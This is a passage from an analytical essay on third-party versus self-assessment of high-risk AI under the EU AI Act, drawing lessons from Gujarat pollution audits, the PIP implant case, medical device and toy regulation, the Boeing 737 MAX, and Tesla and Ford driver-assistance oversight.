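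Some evidence supports this worry. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union listed the slow setup of national conformity assessment frameworks among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected, even though most Annex III systems don't need an outside assessor.

Finally, self-assessment makes it clear who is responsible. The ranking company can't tell a court that it relied on an assessor's approval. But the provider also remains responsible under Annex VII, which weakens this argument for self-assessment. Jacobs and colleagues also warn providers that a CE marking does not protect them from product liability. The main danger of certification is probably complacency, since a managing director who has a certificate may stop asking whether recruiters catch errors.

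### The case for outside assessment

In a June 2021 joint opinion on the proposal, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked lawmakers to generally require third-party assessment of high-risk AI before sale. They acknowledged that data protection law has no such requirement for high-risk processing, but argued that the risks of AI were not yet fully understood.

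The Commission and the data protection authorities both saw that the field was young, but they drew opposite conclusions about requiring notified bodies. The Commission worried that there were too few competent assessors, while the authorities worried that providers might not recognise the risks in their own systems. Both can be right, in which case the sensible policy would be to train assessors quickly and begin third-party assessment with the systems that could do the most harm.

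BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, also pressed for independent assessment of high-risk systems. Consumers usually have some protection from bad products because they can choose others. But competition between providers does little to protect job applicants, who don't choose the employer's ranking software and usually can't tell whether it works.

The testing industry has for years argued for more independent checks, which would earn it money. In September 2026, the TÜV-Verband called for independent bodies to test powerful AI models before launch. Two months later, its *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* announced that members' joint AI certification programme would start regular operation in 2027. The pilot partners included a software company and the police of Baden-Württemberg.

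The announcement also cites a TÜV survey in which 73% of respondents considered voluntary certification and quality seals from independent bodies important. This is weak evidence for outside assessment, because people can value a seal without knowing whether the assessors find anything. The programme could produce much better evidence if its operators published how many systems initially failed, as the American certifier UL did for electrical products. For AI, the most useful figure would be how often an outside trial found a lower catch rate than the provider reported.

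A stronger argument for outside assessment is that the Commission's case for internal checks assumed strong enforcement afterwards, which looks doubtful for human oversight. If a hiring system's screen leads recruiters to approve everything, the flaw might never be discovered after sale, so it is a good candidate for a check beforehand.

### Doubts about both routes

Some critics think that changing who does the assessment would not solve the problem. Legal scholars such as Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung doubt that a framework developed for product safety is suited to protecting fundamental rights. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have also criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers.

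Suppose the ranking software gives lower scores to people with career gaps, and recruiters accept those scores. An assessor can measure how many women this affects, but whether the employer has a good enough reason for it is a legal question that courts answer by looking at the particular job. A notified body with long experience of lifts and boilers may be no better than the provider at judging that reason, and its certificate could make a contested judgement look like a measurement.

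But much of human oversight does not depend on contested judgements. An outsider could measure how many clear-cut errors, such as misread dates, the recruiters catch. The critics' objection is a good reason not to treat a certificate as proof that a system respects fundamental rights, but it does little to justify skipping this measurement.

### AI in regulated products

Jacobs and colleagues wrote the most detailed recent analysis of these procedures. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS, but write in a personal capacity. DAkkS is a non-profit authority that checks the competence of assessors. It doesn't sell certificates, though more outside assessment would presumably mean more work for it.

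Their article, published in July 2026, mapped the procedures for every product law in Section A of Annex I. Many differ greatly from Annex VII. In particular, four of the standard modules do not include a mandatory audit of the quality management system:

| Module | What it checks |
|---|---|
| B | An outside body examines the product type |
| C | The manufacturer ensures that its products match the approved type |
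| F | An outside body verifies products against the approved type |
| G | An outside body verifies an individual product |

These checks may be enough for a gas cooker, which won't behave differently unless a part wears out, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that they are not enough for an AI system that keeps learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict. A single inspection can't settle whether such a system complies, so it also matters how the company handles changes and surprises. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) reach a stricter conclusion about AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little human involvement. They argue that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

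The Commission proposed adding the missing audit of the quality system, but its draft also dropped the rule that assessors must examine the technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that under a module based only on quality assurance, an assessor could approve the company without testing the AI system. Under the final amendment, a notified body that assesses AI in a product must examine the technical documentation, audit the quality system and return for surveillance, and it can demand further tests.

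Their other main criticism still applies. An AI safety component in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. Lawmakers mostly wrote those laws without AI in mind, and sorted products by traditional risk factors such as toxic materials or the size of a boat. If a manufacturer adds AI to a product that the law treats as fairly harmless, the product may become more dangerous without the AI counting as high-risk.

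Software custom-made to guide one patient's treatment can belong to the highest risk class for medical devices because a mistake could be fatal. But the medical device rules exempt most custom-made devices, including this kind of software, from third-party assessment. The AI in it therefore doesn't count as high-risk under the AI Act, and the human oversight requirement does not apply. Jacobs and colleagues think lawmakers probably did not intend this gap and call for them to close it urgently, but the 2026 amendments did not close it.

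The amendments may reduce what notified bodies have to check. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already offers equivalent protection, so that providers can skip some of the AI Act's requirements. The Commission may limit the human oversight requirements in this way. The amendment does not allow the overall level of protection to fall, but someone will have to decide whether, for example, a general usability rule for medical devices protects patients as well as Article 14 does.

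Lawmakers are also revising the medical device rules. On 3 December 2026, the day the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform, the TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members would lose business if there were fewer checks, but the Standing Committee of European Doctors shares part of the concern. During the negotiations on the 2026 amendments, the committee called for medical devices to stay under the AI Act, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

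### How many assessors there are

According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a testing company may assess AI systems under the Act only after a national authority has verified and designated it, then notified the Commission and the other member states.

It is hard to establish how many bodies have been designated. Article 35 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list, but no designations seem to have been widely reported as of early December 2026. The number is probably very small, since by June most member states had not named both of the authorities they need. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) reports that the TÜV-Verband was still asking for notification processes to be built up quickly in July, when Germany's implementing law passed its last parliamentary stage. Pre-market assessment was also on the agenda of the European AI Board, which brings together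 the member states, on 17 September (Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*).

The amendments are meant to speed up the designation of notified bodies. A body that applies under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application, if the product law allows it. In the application, the body must use a new list of codes to specify which systems it wants to assess. Eleven codes refer to product laws, three to biometric systems and eight to technologies, such as systems that process images or text. A body could therefore qualify to assess emotion recognition in video but not in speech.

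None of the codes refers to testing human overseers. Notified bodies must have staff who know the Act's requirements, so an authority could still ask about such testing. But a body with excellent image-recognition engineers could have no one who has run an experiment on people.

Hiring, education and the other areas that rely on self-assessment have no codes of their own. If the Commission required notified bodies to assess systems in one of these areas, as Article 43 allows, it would probably have to add codes to the list, and authorities would then have to designate assessors. The Commission could not make this change quickly after a scandal unless it had prepared in advance.

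As a temporary solution for AI in products, bodies already notified under a Section A product law may assess high-risk AI if an authority has checked certain points, including their independence and competence. According to the amending regulation's recitals, this arrangement lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The duties for AI in products begin about six months later, on 2 August 2028. The arrangement therefore helps manufacturers that want a certificate early, but may not help those that wait unless authorities process the applications in time.

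It does not help providers of biometric systems. Their duties begin on 2 December 2027, and without finished standards most will need an assessment by a body designated under the AI Act itself. If there are too few of these bodies, companies could be unable to sell compliant systems, and the Commission would probably come under pressure to postpone the duties again.

If the AI Office supervises a high-risk system that needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission. This could happen if OpenAI built an emotion recognition tool on its own model. The Commission must delegate the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the delegation immediately if the body does the job badly. This gives the body a reason to satisfy the Commission as well as the provider, although the provider still pays the body directly.

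## How well outside assessors perform when the company pays them

Under the AI Act, a provider that needs an outside assessment can choose among the notified bodies designated for its kind of system, so a body that refuses many certificates risks losing clients to a more lenient one. Notified bodies have to inform one another of refusals, which makes it harder for a provider that fails with one to try another. But a provider can still go to the most lenient body first. In a trial at factories in western India, economists measured how much a similar arrangement can distort an audit.

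### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Originally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for submitting a false report, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

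Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Together with the regulator, the economists ran a two-year trial at 473 plants. They left 240 on the ordinary arrangement and moved the other 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

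- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- the auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the ordinary arrangement. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up figures that narrowly passed.

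Their results for all pollutants make it possible to calculate the reliability of an auditor's report in the same way as for a provider's declaration:

| | Plant chooses and pays | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors reported as excessive | At most 35% | At most 86% |
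| Reliability of a report that a reading was within the limit | At most 66% | At most 92% |

The last two rows assume that auditors never reported an acceptable reading as excessive, which favours the auditors. Under the ordinary arrangement, an auditor's report that a reading was within the limit raised the chance of this being true from 56% to at most 66%, a small gain for an outside audit with so many safeguards.

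These figures also give some idea of how much a notified body might improve reliability. In the invented example with 89 declarations, reliability would rise from 64% to 73% if assessors stopped 35% of the non-compliant AI systems, and to 93% if they stopped 86%. The terms on which assessors work could therefore matter as much as whether the law requires an outside assessment.

Assessors of AI may not behave like Gujarat's auditors. Leniency is harder to challenge under a vague requirement than under a numerical limit, since nobody can prove that a generous reading of "effectively overseen" is wrong. But there are few notified bodies, and they have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues expect concern for reputation to keep auditors honest more effectively in markets with few auditors, but add that recent American experience suggests it is not enough without regulatory oversight.

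### What the trial can and cannot credit

The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Paying auditors centrally might have achieved little if plants could still choose them, because auditors known for leniency would still have attracted more work. Higher fees alone probably wouldn't have helped either, since auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing figures.

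When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new arrangement jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other group. This is separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, but it is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random.

In the trial's second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them than at the plants that had hired them. The new arrangement therefore did not get its results simply by attracting more honest auditors.

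More honest audits also led plants to pollute less. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economics research network J-PAL. But the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, and in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

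A notified body can do more about a violation than Gujarat's auditors, who could only report it and hope that the regulator acted. A provider that needs a certificate cannot lawfully sell its system until the notified body issues one.

Gujarat adopted a version of the new arrangement across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price, so companies can no longer choose their auditor or bargain over the fee. 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations, reports that the revised scheme also includes re-checks by academic experts. It is less clear whether the audits have stayed accurate. Duflo and colleagues warned that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

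### Implants filled with the wrong gel

Europe's best-known certification failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. PIP appointed the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. TÜV Rheinland also certified the design of PIP's implants in 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into the highest risk class for medical devices.

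From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a gel other than the one in its approved file. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. By then, an estimated 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had received PIP implants, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP le TGI de Paris écarte la responsabilité du certificateur TÜV*. The French authorities recorded more than 7,500 ruptures.

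TÜV Rheinland's auditors had examined documents and procedures, including those of PIP's purchasing department. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, they could have found there that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from the database but had not falsified its records for the approved gel. Its employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew that an audit was coming.

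TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) states that the assessor's role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that the criminal courts found PIP had defrauded TÜV Rheinland too. In the civil case, TÜV Rheinland also argued that comparing purchases with production was complicated, because an auditor would have to pick out one gel among many raw materials and allow for existing stock. This would explain missing a small shortfall in gel purchases, but it is less convincing for a year in which PIP bought no gel.

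French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, but the Cour de cassation later overturned that ruling. In 2021, the appeal court found TÜV Rheinland at fault in related cases. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety, according to Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

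Meanwhile, a German court had asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. It had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left the conditions under which patients could claim compensation to national law.

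Under this rule, an auditor who never looks at the purchase records may never see the evidence that would oblige it to look further. The auditors had looked at PIP's records, so in 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duty, since the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. It sent the question of compensation back to a lower court. The earlier ruling had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants sold from 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the anomaly could be found only from the November 2004 audit onwards. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) cites two further French rulings from 2024 that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections.

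The rulings don't establish that PIP's notified body, TÜV Rheinland, failed because PIP paid it. Its auditors seem to have missed evidence that was available to them, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported figures they must often have known were false. A randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, might have missed the same evidence if it had announced its visits and checked each document separately.

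The case is also a single failure, and the courts that examined it already knew about the fraud. It can't show how many unsafe devices notified bodies have kept off the market.

### Stricter rules for notified bodies

EU lawmakers replaced the old directive with a regulation in 2017. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years, and each body had to obtain a new designation under stricter conditions. In 2023, lawmakers gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, partly because notified bodies could not process all the applications in time under the new rules. AI providers could face the same shortage of assessors.

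The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies provides for periodic audits but doesn't mention unannounced ones. A surprise visit to the CV-ranking company's office might not reveal much, because the recruiters who use the software work elsewhere. An assessor would learn more by comparing records the company keeps for different purposes. For example, if the test report describes a trial with 20 outside recruiters, the accounts should show payments to them. If the report is about version 3.2, the calendar should show that the trial took place after that version was built.

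### Devices approved first in Europe or in America

Medical devices also allow a comparison between private assessors and a public one. In Europe, manufacturers of higher-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body that they choose and pay. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, decides whether such devices can be sold.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that had received the CE marking between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, authorities or manufacturers had issued safety alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%), compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjustment for device type, company size and other factors, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices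 approved first in the EU (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

This is consistent with notified bodies being more lenient than the FDA, but there are other explanations. The two systems differed in what evidence they required as well as in who judged it, and even a strict assessor has to approve a weak product if it meets a weak requirement. Manufacturers also chose where to apply first, and those with less evidence may have preferred Europe. Their devices might have caused more problems whoever assessed them.

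The "EU first" group also includes devices that never received American approval, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*. Calculated from the published totals, these made up 103 devices, or 44% of the group. The FDA may have kept some dangerous devices out, which would count in its favour, but other manufacturers may never have applied. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically but could not remove the underlying differences between companies.

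Recalls are an imperfect measure of an assessor's work. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared two American approval routes, using records for 28,556 devices. Devices on the stricter route, which requires clinical trials, had 2.7 times the risk of recall. This is probably because the stricter route handles riskier devices, which doctors and regulators may also watch more closely after sale.

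To compare notified bodies, researchers would need to know which one approved each recalled device, but that information has been hard to get. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes an attempt to obtain it for 192 devices that British authorities had issued alerts about. Researchers asked the manufacturers for the approving body's name, the clinical data and details of the fault, and only four manufacturers supplied them. Another review, *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, quotes an email in which a notified body said it was working "on behalf of the manufacturer" and considered the clinical data commercially sensitive.

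A provider can ask around in the industry to find a lenient assessor, but a hospital or job applicant has almost no way to learn which assessors are strict. For AI, authorities could reduce this problem by publishing each notified body's refusal rate and the number of its certificates that later turned out to be wrong. The second figure would be more informative, because a high refusal rate could also mean that a body attracts weak applicants.

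### Toys with and without compulsory outside tests

The FDA comparison is between two kinds of outside assessor. Toys are closer to the choice in the AI Act, because the US requires outside testing and the EU mostly doesn't. In the US, a laboratory accepted by the safety regulator must test all toys for children aged 12 and under, according to Murray's (2024) testimony to a commission of the US Congress. In the EU, the manufacturer or a third party can carry out the assessment, according to Portail Qualité's *Toy Safety in the EU*.

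Ismail, Haniff and colleagues (2020) compared the two systems in *The Approach to Safety of Children's Toys* and concluded that the additional third-party inspection gives consumers important protection. They worked from laws, documents and earlier research and did not test any toys, so their comparison describes well what each system requires but can't establish how many unsafe toys the additional inspection stops.

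Recall statistics would not settle this either, because a country that inspects more toys will find more unsafe ones, even if its toys are safer. Comparing the two markets before and after the American requirement would not isolate its effect, because the United States passed a new toy law in 2008 and the EU adopted a new directive in 2009, both after a wave of recalls. Any improvement in one market relative to the other could come from other parts of those laws.

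Researchers could compare the two markets directly by buying similar toys at similar prices in both and having one laboratory test them all for the same hazards. If the true failure rates were 30% in Europe and 20% in the United States, they would need about 300 toys from each market for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is over three times as many as the 88 radio toys in the EU's 2025 campaign, but feasible.

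Even this study might underestimate what outside testing achieves. A manufacturer that sells the same toy in both markets has to pay for the American test, so European children benefit from it too. A separate comparison of toys sold in only one of the markets could address this, though the companies that make those toys may differ in other ways.

### Checking the assessors of AI systems

Nobody seems to have re-checked AI auditors' work as thoroughly as engineering colleges re-checked the work of auditors in Gujarat. In New York, employers can leave an unflattering bias audit unpublished, so the good results in published audits may be due more to employers choosing which ones to publish than to lenient auditors. Requiring every result to be sent to the regulator would remove that explanation, and would be easier to introduce than assigning auditors at random.

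Independence and access can also conflict. Eticas was independent of the Spanish police whose risk program it audited, but an outside auditor needs the case files to tell whether officers caught errors. A company that hires its own auditor can provide such records, but it can also decline to rehire the auditor. In Gujarat, the law required plants to admit an auditor they had not chosen, so the auditor had access without depending on the plant for future work.

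No published AI audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested overseers by planting errors in a working system and counting how many they caught. An assessor could run this test on the ranking software, and an authority could then have a second team repeat it with other recruiters.

The comparison would be less precise than for pollution. Suppose each team tests ten recruiters on 20 planted errors each. If the true catch rate is 80%, the two results could easily differ by up to eight percentage points by chance, and by more if some recruiters are much better than others. A re-check could expose an assessor that accepted the 80% figure when outside recruiters catch only 40%, but it could not settle a disagreement between 80% and 75%.

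Re-checking a fifth of the certificates, as in Gujarat, may also be too little at first. If a notified body certifies five AI systems a year, the authority would re-check one. Even if a third of the body's certificates were wrong, the authority would take three years on average to find the first wrong one. While there are still few certificates, authorities could repeat the trial for every certificate, then reduce the share for assessors whose results the repeat trials confirm.

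## Aircraft and cars: safety cases that depend on people reacting in time

Aircraft and car makers have relied for decades on the claim that a person will step in when automation fails. When that claim proves false in a crash, investigators can often reconstruct what the person did, second by second. They can then compare the manufacturer's assumptions about people with how the person behaved, which nobody can yet do for declarations under Article 14.

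### Boeing employees who check for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a design, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's staff. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the Boeing 737 MAX calls these employees authorised representatives. They check on the FAA's behalf whether their employer's design meets the rules. The FAA supervises them and can keep particular checks for itself.

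Delegation is stricter than internal control under the AI Act, which lets the CV-ranking company sign its declaration of conformity without outside approval. But delegation is less independent than assessment by a notified body, because the person responsible for raising objections to a design works for the company that wants to sell it.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push the aircraft's nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS acted when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, so a faulty sensor could cause MCAS to push the nose down during a normal climb.

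Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, and judged that pilots would cope. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate or certify aircraft, later examined this judgement. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out what Boeing expected:

- pilots would notice the malfunction, because a wheel in the cockpit would turn, the control column would become heavier or the flight path would change
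- they would immediately correct the stabiliser with the switches on their control columns
- if it kept moving, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the stabiliser's motor.

FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. Based on them, Boeing classified the malfunction as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

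Regulators generally tolerate a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only once in a billion. If MCAS malfunctioned as often as its "major" classification allowed, pilots would have to recover 9,999 times out of 10,000 to keep crashes to one in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, Boeing would have needed about 30,000 simulated malfunctions with no failed recoveries. (The same calculation gave 59 planted errors for the ranking company.) A trial of that size is unrealistic, so the classification had to rest largely on judgement about how trained pilots would respond.

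### What Boeing tested and what the crews faced

In simulator tests, Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have, and pilots assessed how serious the problem was. They could see the wheel turn, feel the heavier column and watch the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to this movement, whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor.

On a real flight, the same faulty sensor also sets off other alarms. The captain's control column shakes to warn of a stall, and alerts show that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ. The pilots in Boeing's tests had only one problem to recognise, with none of these other alarms.

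According to the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing had withheld the simulator result from the FAA.

The malfunction occurred on three flights. On the first, a flight by the Indonesian airline Lion Air, the crew corrected several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the motor. When he switched it on again, the problem returned, so he switched it off and left it off. The crew flew the rest of the way by hand and landed safely.

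A different crew flew the same aircraft next, on 29 October 2018. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, adding a description of what a faulty sensor could do and an instruction to switch off the motor and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing the same malfunction switched it off, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that the motor was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

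None of the three crews reacted as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. A test that recorded only whether the aircraft survived would have counted the first flight as a success and missed how long the crew took to find the right procedure. The Ethiopian flight suggests that a written warning may achieve little, even with professionals who have strong reasons to read it.

### The recommendations and the change in the law

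The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a malfunction, and to require the same from makers of other airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, with help from experts on how people interact with machines, and to write those methods into its rules. Two more recommendations concerned cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

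In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found no way to evaluate the probability of human error for a particular design. By 2019, the NTSB thought it likely that better methods existed, but was concerned that manufacturers still didn't commonly use them and regulators didn't require them. Aviation has a long record of accident research and still had no agreed test after 17 years, which suggests that the committee drafting the AI standard on oversight has set itself a hard task.

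In December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating checks of critical airliner design features until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA must also approve the employees whom an airliner manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf. The law required newly certified airliners to have modern alerting systems, but two years later Congress exempted the last two versions of the 737 MAX. In return, Boeing had to add another way to check the sensors and a way for pilots to silence false alarms.

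An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing gave human factors too little consideration given their importance for safety, and that employees doing the FAA's work could still face retaliation. The panel studied Boeing's organisation and safety culture but did not test pilots, so its findings can't show whether the assumptions about pilots have become more accurate. No published evaluation seems to have measured that.

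### Cars that manufacturers certify themselves

American car makers have more freedom than aircraft makers. They certify that their own new models meet federal safety standards, and they don't need any authority's approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. In the EU, a national authority must approve each model first, usually relying on tests by a designated technical service. The approval applies in every member state.

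Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, shows how much American carmakers decide for themselves. Tesla certified that the car met all applicable standards and put the first ones into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit the same day. It will examine the data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A provider under the AI Act makes a similar decision when it concludes that its system is not high-risk, but it seems very unlikely that a regulator would audit a hiring tool on its first day in use.

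Self-certification also covers only what the standards cover. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) points out that the United States has no federal performance standard for systems that monitor drivers' attention. A company can therefore truthfully certify a car with a driver assistance system without showing that drivers supervise the system. If they don't, NHTSA has to find the problem later and treat it as a defect.

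### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The NHTSA examined 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside about half, for instance because the data were insufficient or another driver was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
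|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
| The car left the road where grip was poor, such as on a wet surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |

The regulator concluded that Autopilot's capabilities led drivers to trust it, while its controls did not do enough to keep them attentive. Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

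The 211 crashes are cases in which drivers failed to intervene in time. A driver who brakes in time usually leaves no crash report, so these figures can't be used to calculate how often oversight worked. If drivers had faced 1,000 such hazards, they would have missed 21% of them, and if they had faced a million, 0.02%. The findings are still strong evidence of a design problem, because the same pattern appeared across all Tesla models.

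In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update. The update enlarged the warnings on some models, tightened monitoring just after drivers switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic controls off the highway, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also let drivers choose a simpler way to switch the system on, which was meant to prevent confusion about whether the car was steering.

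Four months later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes, of all three types, in cars that already had the update. When the regulator's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. Drivers could choose whether to use the simpler way of switching Autopilot on, and they could reverse that choice while driving.

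Twenty crashes alone don't show that the update failed, because it could have prevented many others. The regulator asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven on Autopilot by cars with and without the update. It also asked how Tesla had validated the changes, including whether it had tested them with human participants. A market surveillance authority could ask the ranking company the same two questions about its redesigned screen.

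By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is much harder to establish whether the update made drivers more attentive. As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the inquiry began, NHTSA does not seem to have published a conclusion.

Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. A member of Congress asked the regulator whether it had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed, the condition its testers had tried two years earlier. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported new deaths involving Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's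 more capable system. The public versions of the records are redacted, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge what the drivers were doing.

### A monitor that a glance could satisfy

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways while a camera tracks their eyes. The NTSB investigated two crashes from early 2024 in which Fords using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour, killing three people.

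In the five seconds before he hit a stopped car in San Antonio, the driver looked at his car's central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, so he watched the road for one second in total while the Ford covered about 170 metres. The monitor gave a warning only after the driver had looked away for five seconds without a break, and each glance at the road restarted the count.

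In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using a phone. The monitor recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds. Investigators recreated her position in an identical car and asked someone to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The monitor recorded that person as looking at the road too.

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, has stricter criteria for its top ratings:

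| What the driver does | Ford's monitor in these cars | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Looks away once for a long time | Warns after 5 seconds | Warns after 3 seconds |
| Looks away repeatedly for short periods | Restarts the count at each brief glance back | Detects a total of 10 seconds within 30, and restarts only after 2 seconds on the road |
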